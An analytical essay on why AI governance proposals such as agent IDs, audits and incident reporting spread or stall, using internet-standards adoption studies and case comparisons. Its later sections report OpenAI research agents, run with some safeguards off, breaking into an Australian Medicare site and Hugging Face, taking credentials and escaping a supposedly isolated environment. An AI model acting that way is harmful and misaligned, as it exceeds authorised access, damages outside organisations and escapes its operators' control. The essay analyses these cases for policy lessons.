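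According to Bolt, Sacks also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that carry on. Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, than on government approvals. The EU will soon have both kinds of rule, since its strict liability rules start on December 9, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

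Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even if no one audits it. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Victims also have to prove what went wrong inside the company. An independent audit report could be some of their best evidence, so a developer that expects lawsuits may prefer not to commission an audit unless the law requires it.

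## Which features predict uptake

No statistical study appears to have examined which AI governance proposals succeed. The closest evidence comes from internet standards, which number in the thousands and have had decades to succeed or fail.

### What happened to 251 internet standards

*A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues, 2017) examines 251 standards that the IETF published between 1983 and 2011. Experts labelled each standard a success if its intended users widely adopted it, and a failure otherwise. They also recorded features such as whether the standard faced an established rival and how much of the internet would have to change. The team used logistic regression to estimate how each feature shifts the odds of success.

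Guérin, a member of the team, describes the sampling in a talk (2018, in *Network Technology Adoption*). The team drew about 450 standards from roughly 2,500, kept the balance between six technical areas, and discarded almost half while cleaning the data. In a random sample of 200 standards, about 60 per cent had succeeded.

Standards were more likely to succeed if they made other protocols more useful, and less likely if they faced an established rival or didn't work with the earlier version of the same protocol. Among protocols for routing and network operations, those that improved security or scalability tended to succeed. But *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015), a preliminary study, found that security extensions were the most likely to fail among new application and transport protocols. This may be because an operator that secures its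 own network protects itself, whereas a security extension for an application often does nothing until the other side supports it too. Agent IDs also often do nothing until the other side supports them.

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) added data on authors, emails and drafts, which existed for only 155 of the 251 standards. It compared models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen successful standard a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the 155 standards, a model using the original features scored 0.62. With the new features added, the same method scored 0.82, and a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, scored 0.84.

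The paper gives coefficients instead of counts, but a reader can work out the counts. For a yes-or-no feature, the coefficient appears to be

coefficient = ln(successes ÷ failures)

among the standards with that feature. For standards with an author in Asia it is −0.8755, which equals ln(5 ÷ 12), and the paper confirms that there were 17 of them. The same calculation for other features, with the published p-values as a guide to the size of each group, gives these figures:

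| Feature of the standard | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces an earlier standard | 37 of 45 | 82% |
| Makes other protocols more useful | 35 of 51 | 69% |
| New, with no established rival | 33 of 51 | 65% |
| Needs change only at the two ends of a connection | 36 of 56 | 64% |
| All standards | 88 of 155 | 57% |
| New, with an established rival | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Needs change across the whole internet | 5 of 20 | 25% |

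The top and bottom rows differ clearly from the average. The advantage of changing only the endpoints is much smaller, at seven points, and could easily be chance in a group of 56. The paper prints two coefficients for replacing an earlier standard, 1.53 and 0.53. The smaller one is almost certainly a misprint, since the other coefficients that appear twice agree.

Most facts about the authors made no significant difference to uptake. Standards with an author in Asia had lower uptake, but McQuistin and colleagues warn against reading much into 17 cases, and suspect that the labels may favour technology used in North America and Europe.

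### How far to trust these results

The significance tests are weaker than they look. Judging by the coefficients, each test seems to compare a group's success rate with 50 per cent, when the useful comparison is with the other standards. McQuistin and colleagues also counted a result as significant at a p-value of 0.1 or less, a loose threshold that one useless feature in ten would pass by luck. They began with 177 candidate features and reported on 48, of which 14 passed. About five of the 48 would pass by luck alone, so some of the 14 are probably real predictors, but the tests can't show which.

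The AUC of 0.84 is probably too high as well. The team selected features by checking which ones correlated with success, apparently on the same 155 standards it later used to score the model. One of the best predictors was how often other standards cited a standard in the year after publication. That count isn't available when someone is deciding whether to back a proposal, and a standard may be cited because people have already begun to use it.

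We also can't learn much about design from the success of replacement standards. The IETF mostly replaces protocols that people already use, so the new version starts with users who want it. Presenting an unwanted proposal as a new version would not make it succeed.

Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, examined a random sample of 20 documents from the IETF's RFC series and questioned their authors. Three had high deployment, six medium and three some. Three had a single known implementation, four had unknown deployment, and one was an opinion piece with nothing to deploy. Huitema says the sample is too small to estimate rates, but the individual histories show how hard it is to separate cause from effect. One standard's authors said that slow uptake by industry had delayed their work. For another standard, the delay may have led some companies to lose interest.

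All these studies leave out proposals that the IETF never published. In 2020, contributors submitted 7,547 drafts, many of them presumably revisions of the same text, and 309 documents were published. A 60 per cent success rate among published standards therefore doesn't show how likely the average draft is to succeed, and most AI governance proposals are closer to drafts than to published standards. The studies also didn't record who paid for adoption, whether free code existed or whether anyone enforced a mandate, so evidence on those features has to come from individual cases.

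### Why internet-wide changes usually fail

*Architectural innovation* (2012) explains failed upgrades, including DNSSEC, with a model called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 5 and a hare is worth 3. A hunter who goes after the stag gets nothing if the other doesn't join, so hunting the stag is the better choice only if the chance of the other joining is above 60 per cent (5 × 0.6 = 3).

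The problem gets much worse with more hunters. If ten have to take part, each needs to be 60 per cent sure that all nine others will come. If the others decide independently, each hunter must be about 94.5 per cent sure of every other one, since 0.945⁹ is about 0.6. Hunters who all want the stag may therefore still settle for hares. *Quantifying Deployability & Evolvability of Future Internet Architectures via Economic Models* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2018) likewise attributes most of the difficulty of deploying new internet designs to coordination among internet providers.

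IPv6 had an established rival, didn't work with the old version, and required changes across the internet and in other protocols. According to Guérin, the statistical model estimated its chance of success at 1.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a hypothetical version that needed no changes to other protocols, worked with the old version and could spread gradually.

But IPv6 now serves around half of internet users, according to Bucknall and colleagues. One success doesn't refute a 1.5 per cent estimate, but the model did leave out an important cost of staying with the old protocol. The supply of old addresses ran out, and buying them became expensive. IPv6 also improved. In 2009 barely 40 per cent of the websites tested worked as well over IPv6 as over the old protocol, compared with 80 per cent in 2013. Anyone who judged IPv6 after ten years, as RFC 5218 would allow, would have called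 it a failure.

### Comparing the cases

The next table compares eight governance proposals with the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

| Case | Who pays; who benefits | Standards body | Reference implementation | Incumbents' incentives | Gatekeeper | Mandate | Enforcement | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | Domain owners and resolver operators; users | Yes | Yes | Weak, since HTTPS protects sites | None over domain owners | Partial, for registrars | Weak | About 5% of domains |
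| HTTPS and certificate logs | Site owners and certificate authorities; visitors | Yes | Yes | Strong for browser makers | Browser makers | US federal sites | By browsers; published data for federal sites | 95–99% of page visits in Chrome |
| Agent IDs | Companies that run agents; mostly outsiders | Early work only | For some parts | Strong for access control, weak for the rest | None so far | No | None | Access control on sale; no general ID |
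| US compute register | Developers; government | Not needed | Not applicable | Weak, but low cost | None used | Draft rule, abandoned | None | One survey |
| Chip location checks | Chipmakers and buyers; US government | No | Prototypes | Mixed | Nvidia | Bill pending | By Nvidia, for some customers | Over 100,000 chips |
| New York City hiring audits | Employers; applicants | No | Not applicable | Against publishing bad results | None | Yes | Weak, by complaint | Audits found for about 2% of the Fortune 500 |
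| EU high-risk AI standards | Companies; people affected by AI | Yes | No | Mixed: want clarity and delay | None yet | Yes, postponed | Not yet | One standard with legal force |
| Frontier audits | Developers; public | No | No | Mixed | None used | Illinois, from 2028 | Not yet | Voluntary access for evaluators |
| MCP | Developers; the same developers | Not at launch | Yes | Strong | None needed | No | None | Over 19,000 working public servers |

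The entries simplify a good deal, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of this many features, since six yes-or-no features alone can combine in 64 ways. But one counterexample can show that a feature doesn't guarantee success, or that a proposal can succeed without it.

### Standards bodies and free code

Backing from a standards body is a poor predictor of uptake. The IETF backed DNSSEC from the start, yet uptake has been weak. Two international standards organisations backed OSI, which still lost to TCP/IP. MCP had been spreading for a year before Anthropic gave it to a foundation.

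Another example from Huitema's sample is CUBIC, a 2005 method for deciding how fast a computer should send data. Linux adopted it soon afterwards and other major operating systems followed, but the IETF didn't publish a description until 2018. The description was still of some use, because several operating systems took bug fixes from it. Standards bodies may do more to maintain a system than to spread it. The EU's standards are different, because companies can't get a presumption of conformity from an informal document.

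Both technical systems in the table that spread widely, HTTPS and MCP, had free code that others could copy, so someone proposing agent IDs would be wise to provide it too. But free code isn't enough by itself. DNSSEC has had it for decades without spreading widely, and free code won't give a company a reason to identify its agents to strangers.

Building on something that people already use may matter more than either feature, as the statistics on replacement standards suggest. The agent credentials that companies buy extend existing login systems. Illinois added its audits to disclosure rules that large developers already had to follow in other states. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips extended an export regime that already had licences and staff. New York City's hiring audits also used a familiar measure, the impact ratio, but it didn't help much. Building on existing practice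 makes compliance cheaper, but employers may still stay out to avoid publishing a bad result.

### Who pays, and what incumbents want

The clearest pattern in the table is that proposals spread when the party that puts in the work or money also benefits. A developer who connects a database through MCP can use it the same day. Companies buy access controls for their own agents for much the same reason, but the parts of the agent ID proposal that would help outsiders remain mostly unbuilt.

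Certificate authorities did the work of logging certificates, even though most of the benefit went to website owners and visitors, because Chrome would otherwise have rejected their certificates. An immediate benefit can also be too small to prompt adoption. HTTPS protected a website's visitors whatever other sites did, but many small sites waited until certificates were free.

The American compute register fits this pattern less well. It would have cost companies little, but its survival depended mainly on officials, and a new administration saw no benefit in keeping its predecessor's order. The prospects of a proposal that needs a law may therefore depend on what the next government would gain by continuing it, as well as on what companies would pay.

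Incumbents' support is useful but easy to overrate. OSI failed despite IBM's endorsement, and OpenAI and Google support MCP partly because of its success, since large companies have good reason to back a format that is already spreading. Opposition isn't decisive either. The semiconductor industry's trade association opposed the Chip Security Act, but its largest member has since started requiring location software for some customers.

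### Gatekeepers and their reasons to act

Certificate logs are the best evidence that a gatekeeper can increase uptake. Few websites adopted HPKP, the rival safeguard that left the work to individual website owners.

A gatekeeper isn't necessary when adopters benefit directly, as MCP shows. Nor does a gatekeeper help if it doesn't want to act. Browser makers could have pushed website owners towards DNSSEC, but HTTPS already did what browsers needed. Nvidia has had power over its customers for years, but it began to require location software only when Congress was close to requiring it. A gatekeeper's presence therefore predicts little unless one also knows what the gatekeeper would lose by refusing service.

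Timing also complicates the evidence. Chrome did not show its strongest warning against unencrypted sites until few of them were left. A researcher who compared technologies with and without strict gatekeepers would find higher uptake where gatekeepers were strict, partly because high uptake makes strictness practical.

### Mandates that someone can check

Mandates have had mixed results. New York City's hiring law required audits, with daily fines for noncompliance, but researchers found few audits. American and European mandates for OSI also faded after TCP/IP became dominant. The White House order on encryption did much better, although more than half of federal domains still lacked the required HSTS setting at the deadline.

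A great advantage of the federal order was that anyone could check compliance by visiting a website, whereas outsiders usually can't tell whether a New York employer without an audit is breaking the law. Agencies also had less reason than employers to hide, because turning on a security setting doesn't produce evidence for a lawsuit.

Being easy to check isn't enough if failing the check has no consequence. Anyone can find out whether a domain uses DNSSEC, but nothing happens to an owner who doesn't use it. Certificate logs worked differently because the browser checked every new certificate automatically and refused the ones that failed. Chip location checks could come close to this if missing chips led to inspections or lost sales. An audit of a developer's safety culture can't, because nobody can reduce it to a test that a machine runs in a fraction of a second.

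### When the government is the one that must comply

Some AI rules apply to government agencies, and the agencies' compliance shows how well a state can carry out its own AI policy. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined two executive orders and a statute, all from 2019 and 2020. They listed 45 requirements for American agencies, such as publishing a plan or estimating how many AI specialists the government lacked. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one.

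The researchers could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements. Their detailed tables list 12 as implemented (27 per cent), although the main text says 11. Agencies had failed to carry out 7, and the status of the other 26 was unclear. Many of those 26 had no deadline or didn't require anyone to publish anything, so the true implementation rate may have been much higher than 27 per cent.

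Compliance is easier to measure for two requirements that covered many agencies, because both called for public documents. The first required a plan for regulating AI. Only 5 of 41 agencies had published one, and the Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The second required a list of how the agency used AI. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use it, 23 had no published list. Customs and Border Protection ran a facial recognition system that had its own public website, but the parent department's list omitted the system.

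Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, and say that vague instructions made the problem worse. The order on regulatory plans didn't name the agencies that had to write one. The researchers asked a member of the responsible committee which agencies the order covered and got no answer. They accept that there could be other causes. For example, agencies may have doubted that the second order would last, because President Trump signed it in December 2020, after losing the election.

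These results describe 2022, and compliance improved a great deal afterwards. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined similar duties under President Biden's 2023 order. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86 per cent) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they didn't use AI. The improvement on the earlier 12 per cent is too large to dismiss, although that figure covered a somewhat different group of agencies. Of all 266 agencies, only 55 had published either document.

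Clear deadlines and close attention from the White House are a more likely explanation for the improvement since 2022 than a large increase in staff. Of the officials publicly named as chief AI officers, 89 per cent already had another major job, and 65 per cent of agencies hadn't specifically asked Congress for AI funding. If deadlines and attention were the cause, some of what looked like a lack of capacity in 2022 was low priority, and a government can change its priorities much faster than it can hire experts.

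It can also change back, as it did when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Stanford HAI, a research institute that had tracked each duty under the order until June 2024, announced it would no longer update its list. Agencies have continued to publish compliance plans under Trump, but FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reports that they cite many of the same barriers and differ widely in how they handle high-impact uses.

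Publishing a plan is much easier than supervising an industry. New York City's enforcers had to understand hiring software and get calls from the city hotline, and they did badly at both. Illinois will have to read audits of the world's most advanced AI companies, and the federal record contains no evidence that a state emergency agency can do that.

### Vague, premature or not worth the cost

Perhaps many of the proposals failed because they were vague, came too early or weren't worth the resources they required. The explanations so far rest on the assumption that the proposals deserved to succeed.

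Vagueness clearly hindered some proposals. New York City's law depended on the words "substantially assist", and the final definition let employers exempt themselves. The agent ID papers leave open what an ID should contain and who may learn the user's name. McQuistin and colleagues found that standards with more words such as "must" and "should" per page were somewhat more likely to succeed, which they take as a sign that clear requirements help. But the p-value was 0.083, and detailed rules did not secure uptake for DNSSEC or the compute register.

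The claim that a proposal came too early is harder to test, because a supporter can say it about anything that hasn't spread yet. It becomes useful when someone can name what was missing. Until about 2009, good equipment for IPv6 wasn't available and addresses weren't scarce, and uptake rose once both had changed. The EU's committee had to write standards for human oversight before companies had settled on any way of doing it. Frontier audits lack agreed criteria. If the explanation is right in these cases, uptake should improve when the missing piece arrives. If auditors get good criteria and developers still avoid audits, timing wasn't the main problem.

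Cost is the most serious objection, at least for DNSSEC. Once HTTPS had spread, most domain owners may not have needed DNSSEC enough to risk an outage. Guérin makes a similar point about early IPv6, which offered internet providers no extra benefit while old addresses were plentiful. But a discount of €0.28 a year was enough to get a Dutch company to finish setting up DNSSEC for its .nl customers. The cost to a large company with automated systems must therefore be small, so even a modest benefit to users could justify it.

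Low voluntary uptake is a much weaker guide to the value of audits, incident reports or compute registers, because the companies that pay for them get only a small part of the benefit. Judging whether such a proposal is worthwhile requires measuring its effects where it is in use. In the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors, for example, better audits led plants to pollute less. New York City's law has produced over a hundred audits, but the studies of it mostly count documents and don't show whether applicants get fairer treatment.

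Researchers could learn much more from a random sample of proposals than from a table of nine chosen cases. Huitema suggests picking 20 abandoned internet drafts at random and finding out whether each one stopped because of a flaw, a better alternative, a quarrel or something else. For AI governance, a team could take every proposal from a given year, record who would pay for each and who could enforce it before looking at the outcomes, and then follow a random sample. If proposals with some feature succeed 60 per cent of the time and those without it 25 per cent, about 30 of each would be enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

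## What it costs when proposals are not built

A harm is a cost of not building something only if the missing system would probably have changed the outcome. When an AI agent breaks into a government website, supporters of agent IDs, incident reporting and audits can all cite it as evidence for their own proposal. But they also have to explain what would have gone differently. In numbers, they would need to estimate

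avoidable cost = (chance of harm without the system − chance with it) × size of the harm.

Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance each year of a breach that costs $10 million, and a yearly audit would lower the chance to 15 per cent. The audit would save $500,000 a year on average. If each audit costs $200,000, the company loses an average of $300,000 a year by going without it, but if each costs $1 million, the company is better off without it.

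Nobody has figures like these for AI governance. But people can often judge whether a system would have prevented the harm in a particular incident, shortened it or only documented it. The fair comparison is with a version people would realistically have built, since New York City's hiring law did much less in practice than was promised in 2021.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent, whose task was to research medical spending, failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then turned to the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual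 safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information, and Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, also report that it did not access individuals' medical records. The longer-lasting complaint was about how late the government found out. In Australian time, the delay breaks down like this:

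| Period | Length | Why the government did not know |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded the breach but not told the agency |
| September 10 to September 19 | 9 days | OpenAI had emailed the agency, but the news had not reached the prime minister's office |

A duty to report within 72 hours, the usual limit in the Illinois law, would have required OpenAI to send a notice by August 15, 26 days before it did. During those 26 days, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Without such a deadline, OpenAI could decide when to report, and it said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it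 apologised for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The same duty would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it discovered only by going back through billions of old training and evaluation runs. The duty might even have lengthened the delay, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look. If the duty had been limited to deaths, injuries and stolen personal data, it would not have covered this breach.

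Australia's existing rules on data breaches suggest that a deadline could have saved at most 26 days. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors examined 165 breaches that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 cases (71 per cent), the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before reporting it. OpenAI therefore notified the agency faster than the agency usually notified the regulator.

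An agent ID would at most have documented the breach. The agent got in through a public interface that required no account or password, and blocking every visitor without an ID would have shut out the public. If the agent had carried an ID and the server had recorded it, investigators could have confirmed which session was responsible. But Services Australia had nothing to investigate until it received OpenAI's email, and it learned from that email whose model was involved.

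An outside audit is the only one of these measures that might have prevented the breach. An auditor could have asked why agents without normal safeguards were able to reach outside websites, and why nobody was watching them for break-ins. But the audit could have helped only if the auditor had examined OpenAI's internal research before June and persuaded the company to change it.

### The Hugging Face breach

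OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, and reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

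A duty to report known breaches would have achieved almost nothing here, because OpenAI didn't know that it was the source of the attack either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the order of events, based on a talk by the company. On July 16 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI then realised that it was the source, and went public the next day.

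A duty to report near misses might have done more. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already compromised one of its internal systems and caused an outage in early July, and the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the later attack. A report on the outage could have prompted someone outside the company to ask whether the agents were still contained. An auditor could have asked why the research systems lacked the production guardrails. Some auditors would have accepted OpenAI's reason, which was that it wanted to measure what the models could do with some safeguards off, in an environment it believed was isolated.

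With an agent ID, Hugging Face could have known whom to call on July 16, which would have avoided about four days of uncertainty. This assumes that the ID stayed with the agents while they evaded controls and moved through other organisations' systems. Agent IDs are designed mainly for agents whose operators know where they are, and OpenAI did not know that these agents had got out.

| Measure | Medicare | Hugging Face |
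|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Documented it, at most | Shortened the search for the source by about four days, if the ID survived |
| Incident-reporting duty | Shortened the delay by up to 26 days | No effect, unless the duty covered near misses |
| Outside audit | Might have prevented it | Might have prevented it |

An audit might have helped, but it is unclear how likely that was, and the audit would have had to happen at the right time. Both incidents involved internal agents at one company, so they don't show how useful IDs would be against, say, a customer's misbehaving shopping agent.

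### How the price of a fix rises

The case for acting early is clearer for safeguards that many people have to install. Suppose a security fix takes two hours per server. When the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had 100 servers, fixing them all would have taken 200 hours. At 70,000 servers, roughly the unchecked count from February 2026, it would take 140,000 hours, or about 70 people working full-time for a year. Fixing only the 19,388 servers that passed Stein's checks would take about 38,800 hours.

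Those totals overstate the benefit of acting early, because servers built later need the safeguard too. If including it in a new server takes 15 minutes, acting early takes 200 hours for the first 100 servers and 17,475 for the next 69,900. The total is 17,675 hours, so acting early saves about 122,000. AI tools already help write most new servers, so they may reduce all of these figures. They are less likely to reduce the work of finding the owners and persuading them to update.

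Retrofits have drawbacks besides the hours of work they take. Bucknall and colleagues point out that continuing to support an old, insecure version can give attackers a way in. They also cite research on how people judge prices. Someone who already has an insecure product compares the secure one with it, and may refuse to pay extra for security they would have bought if the cheaper product had never existed.

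Few of these losses have been measured in internet security. Site administrators often needed over an hour to install an HTTPS certificate by hand, so two hours per server is a plausible guess. Bucknall and colleagues cite a history that puts the cost of fighting worms and viruses such as Love Bug (2000), Code Red (2001) and Mydoom (2004) in the billions of dollars. Building the missing security measures would have avoided only part of that cost. Love Bug, for example, spread because people opened an email attachment, and encrypting their connections would not have stopped it.

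The Morris worm of 1988 was a warning about internet security that came while the network was still small. It disabled over 6,000 computers, thought to be about a tenth of the internet, which implies that engineers had about 60,000 machines to secure at the time. They kept adding machines for years before most security upgrades existed, and several of those upgrades are still incomplete.

For AI agents, the closest thing to a retrofit cost is the cost of checking their past activity. OpenAI put this at over $500,000 a day, according to a quote in the headline of a report linked from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A month at that rate would cost more than $15 million. Monitoring the agents while they worked would also have cost money, so only the difference is a cost of delay.

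### Costs that leave little trace

Job applicants suffer most of the harm when a law on hiring software is late or unenforced. Researchers have counted the months of delay in the EU and the audits published in New York City, but nobody has measured how many people missed out on jobs as a result. The number could be close to zero if the laws would not have changed employers' decisions.

Where no public rule exists, whoever owns the system or the information sets the terms. After the July breach, Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI publicly for a full record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on July 27 that OpenAI had agreed to neither. The $100 million was a demand, so it does not measure Hugging Face's loss. The only available indication of the damage comes from a small trade site.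 *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its systems.

Other companies also wanted the details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who runs the research centre CSET, urged OpenAI to publish far more so that others could learn from the case. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave a detailed talk at a security conference. An incident-reporting rule would have helped other developers much only if it had produced a faster or fuller account than that talk. The Illinois law, which sends reports to state officials, might not do so.

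Governments without rules or data may also have to make decisions in a crisis. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the Medicare case in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found that the government's well-tested procedures for malicious hacking were not designed to identify an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the breach was anything new, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on. The review called OpenAI's initial disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits.

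On November 10, about seven weeks after the public learned of the breach, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to assess risks, report incidents and accept third-party evaluation of their models. The plans may be good, but the government drew them up in response to a single case, with little information about how common such cases are.

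A duty to report ordinary data breaches can give officials figures to compare from year to year. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) cites official figures of 1,113 reported breaches in 2024, up from 893 in 2023, though some of the increase may reflect better reporting. For AI agents, officials have collections such as the AI Incident Database, which has an entry on the Medicare breach. Its entries draw on public reports, so it could not inform the government while only OpenAI knew about the breach.

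Researchers' time is the hardest of these losses to estimate. No one appears to have added up the hours spent on AI governance designs that nobody has tried. Some of that work is used later, since Australia's plans include audits and incident reports, both of which researchers had proposed by 2020. The larger loss may be the missing test results. Because developers were using MCP's first registration method, its maintainers learned that the method was faulty. Agent IDs have had no comparable trial, so most of the questions their proposers raised are still open.

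| Cost | What someone has measured | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | Length of the delays in reporting | How far a missing safeguard would have reduced the harm |
| Retrofits | Number of MCP servers; time to install an HTTPS certificate | Hours per server for a real MCP fix |
| Late or unenforced laws | Months of delay; number of published audits | Effect on job applicants |
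| Private control | Who holds the votes and the records | What outsiders would have gained from public rules |
| Decisions in a crisis | Time from disclosure to announcement | Whether the resulting rules are worse |
| Untested designs | Nothing | Researchers' hours; what trials would have revealed |

### What not building avoids

The same test applies to the harms a proposal might cause. An ID system that never spreads can't expose what people do with their agents, and nobody has to protect a register from spies if it was never built. These benefits are as hard to measure as the costs above, but avoided outages are easier to measure. For example, users whose networks did not check DNSSEC signatures kept their access during Germany's three-hour failure in May 2026.

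Compliance costs depend on how many cases a rule applies to. The American compute register would have applied to few, but a badly drafted duty to report agents' misbehaviour could apply to many. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if one in a million met the definition of an incident, every billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked its public inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the one email it received from OpenAI.

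Short deadlines also produce mistakes. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, describes how Hugging Face added to its first notice on July 27, then had to issue a correction on July 30 to clarify that the maintainers of the security test the agents were taking had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. An early report can damage the reputation of someone who did nothing wrong. The usual remedy is to require a short first notice and a fuller one later. Hugging Face's experience supports this, because the company stated clearly in its first notice what it did not yet know.

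A safeguard built too early can also outlast its usefulness. The compute threshold in the American register would already have been out of date by 2026, and MCP still supports its faulty registration method for compatibility with older software.

A badly built proposal can be worse than an unbuilt one if it reassures people without protecting them. TrustARC's privacy certificates may have done this, and a New York City audit that merges data from different jobs could mislead applicants in the same way.

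### Whether to wait

Supporters of waiting argue that AI is changing quickly and that later designs will be better informed. In the server example, acting early takes 17,675 hours whatever happens, and saves 140,000 hours only if the fix is both necessary and correct. If the fix is unnecessary, the early work is wasted, and if it is wrong, the owners have to do the job again. On these figures, acting early is worthwhile if the fix has more than about a 13 per cent chance of being both necessary and correct (17,675 ÷ 140,000).

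That threshold is low, but it depends on an invented assumption that fixing an old server takes eight times as long as equipping a new one. If the two take the same time, acting early saves no labour, though it could still prevent breaches in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out any harm the safeguard causes, such as outages or lost privacy.

Bucknall and colleagues reply that delay makes the later change harder, and they think adding security late will be at least as hard for agent protocols as it was for the internet. The point about delay is convincing for anything that thousands of independent parties have to install. The comparison with the internet is less certain, because MCP's maintainers have already made one change that broke existing code, and the internet's engineers did not have AI to rewrite software for them.

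The reply is weaker for a law that applies to a dozen large developers. Parliament can impose a reporting duty on them in 2028 about as easily as in 2026, but it can't recover information about incidents that the companies failed to notice or record in between.

Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals and found that most relied on skilled staff and established processes for managing AI, although the proposals differed on which techniques reduce risk best. Their findings suggest that a government can hire people who understand AI systems before it chooses a proposal, because it will need them whichever one it adopts. The researchers also found that proposals rarely discuss the order in which to introduce measures.

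It would make sense to start with the measures that produce information. For example, a government could require incident reports for three years and let the requirement expire unless the reports proved useful. By then it would know how many incidents an ID might have helped trace and how many an auditor might have caught. Waiting three years would be worse for MCP, because developers would keep adding servers in the meantime.
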